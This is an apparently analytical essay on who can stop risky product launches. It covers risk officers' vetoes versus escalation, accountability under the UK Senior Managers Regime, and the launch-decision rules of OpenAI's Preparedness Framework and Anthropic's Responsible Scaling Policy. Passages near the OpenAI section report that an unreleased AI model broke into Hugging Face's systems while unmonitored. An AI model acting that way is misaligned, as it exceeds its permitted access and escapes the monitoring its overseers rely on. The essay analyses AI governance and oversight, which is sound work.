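Suppose the officer has serious doubts about 20 launches a year. In the first year she objects to all 20, and her superiors overrule her on 12, a rate of 60%. In the second year she makes only the eight objections she expects to win, and they overrule her on one. She has stopped seven launches instead of eight, but the rate has dropped to 12.5%, which looks like growing respect.

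A high rate is just as ambiguous. Her superiors may care too much about revenue, or most of her objections may be mistaken, like most of the prescribing alerts at the Seoul hospital. Some officers also object so that a more senior person will make the decision, as O'Connor did before STS-121, and being overruled does not mean they have failed.

The company should therefore record how every objection ended. In this invented example, two banks have the same overrule rate of 10%:

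| How 20 objections ended | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Superiors overruled the officer | 2 | 2 |
| She withdrew after a repair or new evidence | 9 | 1 |
| She withdrew although nothing had changed | 1 | 13 |
| The product launched with conditions she accepted | 5 | 2 |
| The launch stopped | 3 | 2 |

Objections at Bank A mostly improve products, while at Bank B someone seems to be persuading the officer to give up. If withdrawals with no new evidence count as overrulings, the overruling rate becomes 15% at Bank A and 75% at Bank B. Thiokol's objection to the Challenger launch would belong in that third row. The record should include whether the product team met any conditions the officer set, since a condition that nobody checks is close to an overruling. The company should also list every limit it raised soon after a breach and who approved each change.

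Later outcomes help show whether the officer's objections were any good. If 10% of the launches on which her superiors overruled her lead to serious fraud, compared with 2% of those she approved, her objections contain useful information, even though 90% of the overruled launches did not lead to serious fraud. The record should also include near misses, because serious harm may be too rare to compare.

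These records don't include doubts that the officer never raised. Internal auditors could ask risk staff in confidence which launches they had wanted to oppose and why they kept quiet. Auditors could also check how early product teams consult the officer. A team that brings her a rough draft early probably thinks her opinion will affect the decision.

Many AI developers have too few major launches a year for the overruling rate to mean much. Superiors who overrule half of all objections on average still have a one in eight chance of upholding three in a row, so the board would do better to read the files on all three objections.

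## Who answers for the outcome

When a launch does harm, the file on the risk officer's objection is also the best evidence of who should answer for it, that is, explain the decision to a board, regulator or court that can impose a penalty. Critics of the veto think it makes the business answer for too little, while critics of escalation think it results in no one being held accountable.

### The argument that a veto weakens safety

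The main argument against giving a risk officer a veto has four steps:

1. The people who profit from a risk should own it, which means managing it and answering for the result.
2. A veto moves that ownership to the risk officer.
3. The business then takes less care.
4. So a veto makes launches less safe.

The principle about profit supports making the head of lending answer for a bad launch, but not giving him the last word on it. He knows the loan service best and can change its design in the spring. His bonus grows with the number of loans, so he has little reason to prevent fraud unless he has to answer for it. That bonus is, if anything, also a reason to doubt his judgement about the launch.

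A veto doesn't transfer ownership of a launch to the risk officer, because a power to refuse is not a duty to approve. Suppose she doesn't use her veto, and fraud follows. She may have to explain why she missed the forged documents, but the launch's owner still has to explain why he built and opened a service that accepted them. Both can answer fully for the launch, as an airline captain and dispatcher do for a flight.

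This reply is weaker when the launch needs the officer's signature. A Qualified Person certifies the batch and is legally responsible for doing so, which is more than declining to object. Even without a signature, the head of lending will be tempted to say afterwards that "risk was fine with it". A company can prevent some of this by putting in writing that the officer's silence means only that she did not object, and by refusing to accept that silence as an excuse from the head of lending.

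Whether the business takes less care is an empirical question. People may check their work less if they expect someone else to catch the mistakes, or they may check it more because they have to get it past a reviewer. Berg thought the fall in defaults in his mortgage study might be partly due to loan officers submitting better applications. The argument also applies to an escalation right. If a second look makes people careless, escalation should do so too, since the chief executive can also stop the launch.

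Even if a veto makes the business careless, it weakens safety only if the extra harmful proposals outnumber the extra ones it stops. In the earlier example of 100 launches, 3 harmful ones went ahead under a veto and 5.1 under an escalation right. If the officer still catches 70% of harmful launches, the veto would do as badly only if product teams proposed 17 harmful launches instead of 10 (0.3 × 17 = 5.1), which would be a large but possible drop in care.

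### The argument that escalation leaves nobody answerable

The argument against relying on escalation alone runs as follows:

1. The officer has done her duty once she has raised her concern.
2. The executive has done his once he has weighed it.
3. After a harmful launch, both can truthfully say that they did their duty.
4. So nobody answers for the launch.

It is fair to excuse the officer from answering for a launch she had no power to stop. She should still answer for her objection, including whether she made it clearly and in time. Otherwise she can easily protect herself by objecting to everything, and the chief executive will learn nothing from her objections.

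The executive's excuse is much weaker, because he can consider a concern and still judge it badly. It works mainly when nobody can establish what he knew. Paul Moore and HBOS were still arguing years later about what Moore had told the board and whether the minutes recorded it.

A signed risk acceptance removes most of that excuse. For the loan service, the chief executive might write before Friday that he has seen the test results, expects the cap on loans to keep fraud losses below £2 million, and accepts the risk of opening. If the losses reach £10 million, the board knows whom to question and which assumption failed. Michael Griffin publicly did something close to this before STS-121.

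Signing a risk acceptance makes an executive answerable for the launch, but it doesn't make the launch safe. An executive who signs forty acceptances a year may stop reading them. He may also leave with his bonus before the losses appear, and he can't accept a risk that nobody told him about. His signature also doesn't compensate anyone whose identity a fraudster used.

A bank that gives its risk officer a veto needs the same document. The head of lending should sign for the risk when the officer lets a launch through, and whoever overrides her veto should sign if she blocks it. Accountability is therefore a poor reason to choose one design over the other.

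### Loan officers whose ratings need approval

If reviewers made people careless, loan officers would put less effort into ratings that someone else has to approve. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, tested this on 10,568 credit ratings that 580 loan officers at six Swiss retail banks gave to 3,661 small businesses between 2006 and 2013.

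All six banks used the same tool to rate firms from 1 (most likely to default) to 8 (least likely). It combined a firm's accounts and repayment history with the loan officer's answers to seven questions on matters such as management quality. The loan officer could then adjust the rating if he gave a reason. About 77% of ratings went on to a credit officer, who could change them and had the final say. Loan officers knew in advance which ratings needed approval. Their pay or promotion depended partly on how much they lent, while the credit officers' did not.

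When a rating needed approval, the loan officers proposed ratings about 0.2 of a notch higher, equivalent to raising one rating in five by a full notch. They did not stop trying, and were no more likely to tick "average" for the seven questions or to leave the tool's result unchanged.

The credit officers expected this and marked ratings down, but reversed only about an eighth of the loan officers' upgrades. They mostly corrected open adjustments to the tool's result and hardly changed flattering answers to the seven questions. Loan officers with more experience of the tool relied more on the answers. Even after the corrections, the loan officers' judgement raised reviewed ratings about a tenth of a notch more than unreviewed ones, by simple averages.

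Brown and colleagues had default data for two of the banks, covering 3,889 ratings and 161 defaults in the following year. Firms that loan officers had upgraded were less likely to default, whether or not the rating needed approval. The credit officers' corrections had no detectable relation to defaults. The review therefore left the loan officers' judgement as informative as before but did not detectably improve the ratings.

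These results show that people under review present their case more favourably, especially where the reviewer can't check it. They do not show that review reduces care. If the officer had a veto, the head of lending would probably test the identity check just as thoroughly but describe the results more favourably. He has the same reason to present them favourably if the chief executive decides. Either way, the officer should see the raw test results as well as his summary.

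The study has serious limits. Each bank set its own rules for which ratings needed approval, and several required it for nearly all ratings or almost none, so other differences between the banks could explain part of the result. At the only bank with a good mix of ratings that did and didn't need approval, the estimated effect was 0.16 of a notch, but it fell to 0.09 and was no longer statistically significant once Brown and colleagues controlled for the loan officers' experience and gender. The 161 defaults may also have been too few to reveal useful corrections. Finally, the credit officers could rewrite a rating, which is a different power from only being able to refuse a launch.

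Brown and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Berg's because small-business lending depends more than mortgage lending on what the loan officer has learned about the client, so a reviewer who sees only the file has less to add. Launching a new product is more like small-business lending in this respect. The developers know a great deal that never reaches the file, and a veto holder who reads only the file may correct the wrong things.

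### What losing authority does to effort

In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) studied how authority affects effort, using a laboratory game where a person with authority could keep it or delegate it. Participants often kept it even when delegating was in their financial interest. Those in control put in more effort than was worthwhile for them, and a large percentage of subordinates put in too little, despite a financial incentive to do more.

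Aghion and Tirole predicted that people without authority would make less effort because effort would pay them less. Fehr and colleagues found that many made even less effort than their pay would justify. This finding is better evidence for the worry about carelessness than the Swiss ratings are. It suggests that a head of lending who loses the final say might lose interest in safety even when it pays him to care. But it also counts against escalation, where the risk officer is the subordinate and may investigate too little.

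The finding that people hold on to authority even when doing so leaves them worse off also matters for who designs launch rules. A chief executive may sincerely believe that a veto would hurt the company when he mainly dislikes the idea of giving up the decision.

A laboratory game puts no customers or careers at risk, so these effects could be much larger or smaller in a company. A veto also takes less control from the head of lending than delegation takes from the person who delegates. The head of lending still decides what to build, what to propose and when, and the officer can only reject his proposals.

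### The Senior Managers Regime in Britain

The United Kingdom regulates who answers for what at banks through the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. It introduced the regime in 2016, after the financial crisis, and extended it to most regulated financial firms by 2021. A bank's chief executive and chief risk officer are both senior managers under the regime, as are the heads of key business areas at large banks. Each has a statement of his or her responsibilities.

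Under the Duty of Responsibility, if the bank breaks a regulatory requirement, the regulator can penalise the senior manager responsible for that part of the business. To do so, the regulator must show that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position to prevent the breach.

Suppose the loan service breaks the rules on checking customers' identities. If the head of lending is a senior manager, the regulator would ask what he did to prevent it, and the risk officer's written objection would be evidence against him. The regulator could also ask the risk officer how she ran her own function. If she had a veto, she would also have to answer for not using it, but he would still have to answer for just as much. This is the main legal reply to the claim that a veto moves ownership from him to her.

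The regulators have used their powers after a botched launch. In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers then had trouble using them. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks' financial soundness, fined Carlos Abarca £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly supervised the outsourced work. Abarca had been the bank's chief information officer, not a risk officer.

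The regime is getting lighter in 2026, though this principle remains. Since 24 April, firms have had up to six months to notify regulators of changes to statements of responsibilities, according to *Key update on SM&CR reforms*, a briefing by the law firm HFW. A regulator's record of who was responsible on the day of a launch may therefore be out of date. A firm covering a vacancy now has 12 weeks to apply for approval of a senior manager, who may act in the role until the regulator decides. The conduct rules for senior managers also apply to the stand-in.

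Larger changes are still proposals. In October the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) proposed ending the formal certification of about 139,000 less senior staff, as EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reported. For some senior posts, firms would only have to notify the regulator of an appointment instead of getting approval first, but appointees would still be under the Duty of Responsibility. The consultation closes on 22 January 2027. The changes depend on a bill that was still before the House of Commons in late November, according to the UK Parliament's page on the Financial Services and Markets Bill (2026).

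These proposals would weaken checks before an appointment while keeping the penalties afterwards. EconoTimes reported that the FCA accepts it could have less information and fewer preventive tools. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that some respondents to an earlier government consultation warned that having too few senior posts in the regime could leave gaps in accountability or load too much responsibility onto the people who remained.

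### Whether liability makes a veto holder too cautious

Let p be the chance that a launch is harmful, and let H and S again be the costs of a harmful launch and a needless stop. Stopping the launch is better when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × S, which means when

p > S ÷ (S + H).

If the harm would be 19 times as bad as a needless stop, the company should stop launches with more than a 5% chance of harm. But if letting a harmful launch through would be 99 times as bad for the officer personally as wrongly stopping a safe one, perhaps because she could lose her profession, she will want to stop any launch with a risk above 1%. She will then block launches with risks between 1% and 5% that the company should accept.

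Liability pushes a veto holder towards caution. Whether it makes her too cautious depends on how cautious she was already. If the chief executive decides her pay and promotion, she may suffer as much from a needless stop as from a harmful launch, and she would then object only when she put the chance of harm above 50%. Some liability would improve her decisions by lowering that threshold.

A risk officer's decisions depend a good deal on what she is liable for. Under a test of reasonable steps, she is not liable merely because a launch turned out badly, and a written record of sensible reasons should protect her. Clear standards also help. Airline dispatchers can lose their licences, but written minimums settle most of their questions. A risk officer who has to judge a new product without an agreed limit is more likely to protect herself by refusing.

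Liability can also make an officer less curious, an effect the US Chemical Safety Board feared it would have on offshore workers. If she is liable only for what she knew, she is safer not knowing, so the rules should hold her responsible for what a competent officer would have found out.

An appeal to the board relieves some of the pressure on the risk officer. She can object at 3% and admit that it is a close call, because her objection no longer has to be the company's final decision.

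### Why the board might be the proper body to override

If nobody can override a risk officer's veto, a hired expert decides how much risk the company's owners should bear. The chief executive has wider authority but also has a personal stake in the launch date. The board answers to the shareholders, who can replace its directors, so it has a better claim than either of them to decide that a launch is worth a risk the officer would refuse.

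That claim is strongest when the owners bear the loss. If the loan service loses £2 million to fraud, the loss falls on the people the directors represent. The claim is much weaker when the harm falls on outsiders, who can't vote the directors out, and shareholders may even profit from that harm.

If a company's charter requires its directors to protect the public, they have a proper reason to refuse a profitable launch. But someone must be able to hold them to the charter. If only shareholders can remove or sue the directors, the public has to rely on the directors' goodwill. When a launch could seriously harm people outside the company, a regulator has a better claim to the final decision than any board.

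Directors know much less about the product than either side of the dispute, so having the authority to override the risk officer doesn't make an override sensible. Besides the written objection and its evidence, they need the officer's estimate of how likely the harm is and who would suffer it. They also need to know whether the company could withdraw the product, what a delay would cost, and what she would accept instead. Someone with no stake in the launch should be available to tell them where the two sides disagree about facts and where they only disagree about how much risk to take. The board is responsible for deciding how much risk to take, but it can't settle a factual question, such as whether the identity check works, by voting.

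The directors also need enough time to question the officer in private. If they have only twenty minutes between two other agenda items, they will probably trust whomever they already trusted, usually the chief executive.

When a board overrides a risk officer's veto, the chief executive can remain answerable for the launch by signing the risk acceptance and asking the board to lift the veto. The directors are then answerable for allowing the launch. The minutes should record how each director voted and why. In British banks, the chairs of the board and of its risk committee are also senior managers, so a regulator can ask each of them how they handled the risk officer's objection.

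## OpenAI: advisers recommend, the chief executive decides

OpenAI's internal safety reviewers can advise on a launch but not stop one. The company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets rules for its models' most dangerous capabilities. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of senior staff from across the company, assesses the risks and makes a recommendation, which the chief executive accepts or rejects. A board committee above him can halt a release.

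### What the advisers review

The framework deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks three capabilities that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

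Suppose OpenAI has a new model that is good at finding security flaws. Staff run automated tests and send the SAG the results. The SAG decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs a deeper investigation, such as trials by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a report describing how it could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works, and what risk remains. The SAG can then recommend the launch, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose other terms, such as releasing the model only to vetted security firms.

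The SAG settles a few questions itself. It approves the descriptions of how each kind of harm might come about, decides whether the framework covers a doubtful case, and chooses when to ask for a deeper investigation. Like the Saudi risk officer's power to call a product change "material", these powers affect how much scrutiny a model gets, but "OpenAI Leadership" makes the launch decision.

### Appendix B, clause by clause

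Appendix B of the framework defines "OpenAI Leadership" as the chief executive or a person he designates. Whoever fills that role makes all final decisions, including whether to launch and whether to accept the residual risk. The appendix doesn't limit whom the chief executive may designate, so he could hand a decision to the executive responsible for the product's revenue.

Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them. OpenAI wants a mix of continuity and fresh perspectives, but one-year terms also let leadership remove a member who opposes launches by not reappointing her. The chair makes any final decision the SAG needs, so a majority of members apparently can't overrule the chair.

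One clause lets leadership decide without the SAG's participation, because the SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", meaning to block a decision by prolonging debate. As written, leadership need not wait for a recommendation or even ask for one. OpenAI could instead have set a deadline to address the reasonable worry that advisers might block a launch by never finishing their review.

The chief executive's power to decide alone fits awkwardly with the rest of the framework, which requires adequate safeguards for any High model and makes the SAG responsible for assessing them. If he uses that power, the requirement still applies, but he has to judge for himself whether he has met it.

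The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review decisions and require reports from leadership. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course. Appendix B gives the power to reverse a decision to the board as a whole and does not require a launch to wait while the directors consider using it.

Changes to the framework follow the same procedure as launches, so the chief executive decides on those too. Like Lehman's executives, he can both change a limit and judge whether the company has kept to it. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable ones, but only after rigorously confirming the facts and finding that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. The chief executive's general power to reject the SAG's advice has no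 such conditions.

The SAG has no veto, since it can't stop anyone's decision and its silence delays nothing. As a right to escalate, its position is mixed:

- **Access:** Its recommendations go straight to the chief executive, but Appendix B gives it no right to take a rejected one to the board.
- **Hold:** There is none.
- **Record:** OpenAI documents the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary.
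- **Reasons:** The chief executive owes the SAG no written answer. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major deployments, though it may redact or summarise it.
- **Protection:** Appendix B doesn't protect members from removal. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework, but rejecting the SAG's advice isn't a breach.

### The 2023 version and the promised rewrite

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of the framework, which it called a beta, that December. This version already contained the filibuster clause and the board's power of reversal, in almost the same words, but other rules were stricter.

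| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the SAG | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
| What the board receives | A monthly report and a copy of each case the SAG sends to leadership | "Visibility", and any reports it requires |
| Limit on release | No model that scores above "medium" risk with its safeguards in place | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
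| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the risk scores | Outside evaluation if OpenAI thinks it warranted and finds it feasible |

The change to what the board receives matters most for launches. Under the 2023 rules, the directors would have seen the SAG's objection when the chief executive did. Under the current rules, they may need to know that an objection exists before they can ask about it. Appendix B no longer requires OpenAI to send them every case, though it may still do so out of habit.

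OpenAI had a good technical reason for dropping the "medium" limit. It used to retest a model's dangerous capabilities with the safeguards switched on, and now considers that method flawed. The old limit was also less strict than it looks, because leadership had the final say on changes to the scores. Even so, launching a model that scored "high" would have visibly broken a rule, while the meaning of "sufficiently" can be argued over indefinitely.

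In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. An unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and another model, Astra, seemed close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The changes OpenAI had already made to monitoring, security and training, reported in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, did not affect who decides a launch.

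OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the rewrite by mid-November. In September, its *Path to Astra* still judged that model against the existing thresholds. Later that month, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was working on a framework to codify its new training practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, covers containment, testing, monitoring and incident response. The April 2025 decision rules therefore still seem to be in force.

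### The board's safety committee

The SSC was much weaker when OpenAI (2024) announced it that May, because it could only make recommendations to the full board. It had four directors, including Sam Altman, the chief executive, and five senior employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness and security. Altman therefore helped oversee decisions that the framework assigned to him.

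Four months later the board re-formed the SSC without Altman or the employees. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the SSC would oversee launches "along with the full board" and have the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed.

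That wording describes a delaying veto but leaves unclear whether the SSC can delay a release without the full board and who decides when a concern has been addressed. If the chief executive decides that, he can end the delay himself.

### What the attorneys general required

The SSC's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit, and it wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to object on certain conditions. California Attorney General (2025) set out the terms in a signed memorandum:

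- The SSC belongs to the nonprofit, not the company.
- It can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if the model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds.
- A contract between the nonprofit and the company must give the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The SSC's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He may attend all the company's board and committee meetings, and receives the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they get on safety.
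- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit must notify California's attorney general before making material changes to the SSC's authority.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar conditions covering the Safety and Security Committee's place in the nonprofit, its power to halt releases, its chair, and the directors' duties, but does not mention the approval right. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, called the rule about the mission a critical foundational requirement.

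The power to halt a model that is within the thresholds is unusually useful because it also covers dangers that existing tests don't measure.

The approval right could be stronger still, because a release that needs the SSC's approval cannot go ahead if the SSC does nothing. The memorandum includes both powers but does not specify whether the approval right covers each release or only broader safety policies. It leaves the details to the contract, which OpenAI must give to the attorney general but does not have to publish.

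| Question | SAG | SSC under the 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Which decisions does it cover? | Launches that might reach a High or Critical threshold | Safety and security, including any model release |
| Whose decisions can it stop? | Nobody's | The company's, including the chief executive's |
| What does silence do? | The launch can go ahead | It depends on how far the approval right extends |
| Who can lift its objection? | The chief executive can ignore it | The terms name nobody |
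| Who can remove its members? | Leadership appoints them and need not reappoint them | The terms do not give the chief executive this power |

On paper, the SSC has a binding veto. The nonprofit's board could presumably weaken it by changing the SSC's authority, but it would have to notify California first. Under the memorandum, disputes go to a San Francisco court, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

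Whether the SSC uses its power is much harder to establish. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, O'Brien (2025) reported that Kolter declined to say whether the SSC had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. Kolter said the SSC could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". "Request" is weaker than the memorandum's "require", although he may have been speaking loosely. He also said the agreements largely confirmed powers the SSC already had. Their main effect was therefore to make those powers harder to take away.

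Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, told O'Brien he was cautiously optimistic, particularly if the SSC could hire staff. Without staff, the committee's four members, who have other commitments, would have to rely heavily on what OpenAI's employees tell them, and the company's product teams could keep much of the real authority.

### The Irish subsidiary's board

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is a second set of rules designed to meet the company's legal obligations in California and the European Union. It covers smaller disasters than the *Preparedness Framework*, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage. It also covers manipulation and loss of control over a model.

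OpenAI Ireland Limited is the legal provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the EU, and its board oversees their "systemic risk" for EU purposes. The document does not explicitly give this board the power to delay or refuse a launch. The directors might be able to keep a model out of Europe because their company is responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice. But a parent company can usually replace a subsidiary's directors, so this veto would be fragile.

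The *Frontier Governance Framework* forbids OpenAI to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds an acceptable level, but doesn't say who decides what is acceptable. For more on how OpenAI governs deployment, it refers readers to Appendix B, which points back to the chief executive. OpenAI must write down why it considers the risk acceptable, drawing on the SAG's recommendations "as available and appropriate". That wording could allow a launch without a recommendation from the SAG.

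Management must present material changes to this document to the SSC and the Irish board, and OpenAI must publish the reasons for them within 30 days. These duties don't apply to the *Preparedness Framework*, so OpenAI could amend Appendix B without meeting them. The SSC's approval right may cover such an amendment, but that again depends on the contract.

### Whether the chief executive should have the last word

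The filibuster clause lets the chief executive stop or launch a model without the SAG. The need for speed is a good reason to let him stop a model that is already causing harm. If OpenAI learns on a Saturday that people are using a released model to attack hospitals, he should be able to switch it off at once. But apart from security fixes, few launches are that urgent. OpenAI could let him keep the power to stop a model on his own but require him to wait for the SAG, up to a deadline, before releasing one.

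Giving one person the decision also makes it clear whom the board should question afterwards. Appendix B could make better use of this advantage. It lets the chief executive delegate the decision but does not require OpenAI to name the delegate. It also does not require whoever decides to sign a risk acceptance that answers the SAG's objections, something Michael Griffin in effect did before STS-121.

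Someone has to break deadlocks between the SAG and the product team. The chief executive is a sensible person to settle most of them, because he knows the models better than the SSC and can decide faster. But those reasons don't show that he should settle the ones in which he wants to reject the SAG's advice. Sending those cases to the SSC would take little time unless they are common, in which case the SSC ought to know that.

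The chief executive's power to choose the members of the Safety Advisory Group is a serious problem even if he never punishes a dissenter, because he will naturally appoint people whose judgement he trusts, and they may well share his blind spots. The board's Safety and Security Committee should therefore be less reassured when the group and the chief executive agree.

The SAG also needs independent evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. If the work did move to the teams that build the models, the SAG would be relying on the first line to assess its own products.

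The chief executive also has to deliver revenue as well as safety. The rule that only the mission counts on safety issues applies to the company's directors and the SSC, but on its face it does not cover a launch decision he makes as an executive. Recent events suggest that he can resist commercial pressure. Revell (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*, reported that Altman had put a stock market listing on hold to prioritise safety. Two weeks later, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra over its researchers' security concerns, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

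So OpenAI's advisers can prevail without a veto. But both decisions came while the whole industry was under pressure to slow down, so they are weaker evidence of what would happen if a rival were about to release a better model and few outside the company were paying attention.

The board can reverse the chief executive, which is the strongest reply to all these objections, but this works only if the directors hear of a dispute in time. Appendix B does not make a launch wait while a dispute is reviewed, so a model could go on sale before the board's Safety and Security Committee next met. The committee would then have to withdraw the model from paying customers, and could not recall it if OpenAI had published the weights.

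The SSC gets its briefings on major releases from the company leaders whose decisions it is reviewing. It also has regular contact with safety and security staff, which should help. Kolter can attend the company's board meetings, but Appendix B does not require anyone to mention a rejected recommendation there.

Sometimes staff don't know enough to warn anyone. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the chief scientist says OpenAI underestimated the capabilities of the model that broke into Hugging Face and so was not monitoring it. Better reporting to the board would not have fixed that, but it would help when the Safety Advisory Group has seen a danger and the chief executive disagrees. For those cases, OpenAI could restore the 2023 rule that the board automatically receives every case, and hold the launch until the Safety and Security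 Committee has read the objection.

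## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and equivalent roles

OpenAI's rules give the final decision on a launch to the chief executive, but Anthropic gives it to two people. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules on catastrophic risks, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it. The policy appears to require both to consent, as an airline captain and a dispatcher must, but it has no rule for resolving disagreements between them.

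### How a decision reaches them

Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026. It requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing what its models can do, how well its safeguards work and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Section 3.4 sets out the procedure:

1. Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff look for weaknesses in it, and trusted outsiders usually do too.
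3. The chief executive and the RSO receive the report with this feedback, and decide whether to approve it and what to do with the models.
4. After approving it, they promptly send their decisions, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body without a financial stake in Anthropic that selects part of the board.

The last step is better than OpenAI's current arrangement in one respect, because Anthropic's directors receive the staff's criticisms without having to ask for them. But the criticisms arrive after the decision, and the policy doesn't require Anthropic to delay a launch until the directors have read them.

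### Whether the RSO can refuse

Suppose Anthropic wants to release a new model. The chief executive thinks the model's safeguards against helping people make biological weapons are good enough, but the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) disagrees.

Two passages support the view that the RSO can stop the launch. Section 3.4 gives the determination to both of them, so neither can make it alone. Section 4 also lists "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions" among the RSO's duties, which suggests more than a right to be consulted. On this reading, the model can't be released on Friday without the RSO's approval, even if the RSO simply doesn't answer.

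Unlike the rule for captains and dispatchers, Anthropic's policy doesn't explicitly make approval depend on both people agreeing. It also doesn't require signatures or specify who breaks a tie. A chief executive could argue that he and the RSO decide together as a boss and a senior adviser do, with the boss having the last word. He could also argue that a deadlock should go to the board. The policy is compatible with both readings, so it would be wrong to claim that the RSO has a binding veto. It would also be wrong to claim that the chief executive can override him, because the policy has no override clause.

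The RSO has an unusual advantage in such an argument because he also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", so he could presumably rule that his own refusal stops the launch. The chief executive also cannot change the policy alone. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the LTBT.

A bigger gap is that Anthropic promises to maintain the RSO position, but neither section covers who appoints the RSO, sets his pay or may dismiss him. If the chief executive has these powers, he can end a deadlock by replacing the RSO. A contract or board resolution might prevent that, so the gap in the policy doesn't prove that the RSO is unprotected. Similarly, Anthropic's internal release procedures may include the hold that is missing from the policy.

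### Launches between Risk Reports

Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every new model. If a model it launches between reports is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, Anthropic must publish an analysis of its risks, but the policy doesn't name anyone who has to approve this analysis. The RSO's power over such a launch therefore rests on his general duty to approve "relevant" decisions. The policy doesn't define "relevant", but the RSO can interpret it.

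His position is weaker still when staff start using a model inside the company. Once Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. By then the model may have been writing the company's software for weeks. The next Risk Report must discuss whether such decisions still look reasonable, which is useful for learning but too late for an objection. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on the company's review process before internal deployment, so there is some earlier check.

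### The role since 2023

The first version of the policy, in September 2023, created the RSO to ensure that Anthropic met its commitments and to report on this to the board and the LTBT every quarter. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic also committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

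Version 2.0, in October 2024, changed this job from compliance to decision-making. The RSO would now approve training and deployment decisions, review major contracts, oversee resources, handle reports of noncompliance and interpret the policy. That version also required the chief executive and the RSO to share a decision to deploy with the board and the LTBT before going ahead. It set no waiting period, so the directors might have had only an hour's notice. Version 3.4 no longer guarantees them any advance notice.

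The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* changed what the RSO has to judge. Under the policy as it stood in 2025, a model had to be sufficiently far from certain dangerous capabilities, or Anthropic had to have a specified standard of safeguards in place. If Anthropic needed those safeguards and couldn't implement them immediately, it had to act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. An RSO who objected could point to the missing safeguard, much as a Qualified Person can point to a failed test.

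Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mostly replaced such lists with a requirement to analyse the risks and argue that they are justified. Anthropic also dropped its promise that, whatever its rivals did, it would reduce its own models' risk to acceptable levels. It reasoned that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Semafor reported that the change removed a "binary trigger" for stopping training, and that one board member defended it as a way to avoid "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

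The rewrite lets the RSO object to a danger that no list anticipated. But he now has to argue with a chief executive, who may sincerely disagree, that an assessment is inadequate or that the benefits don't justify the risks. An RSO unsure of his authority would find it much easier to insist on a missing safeguard.

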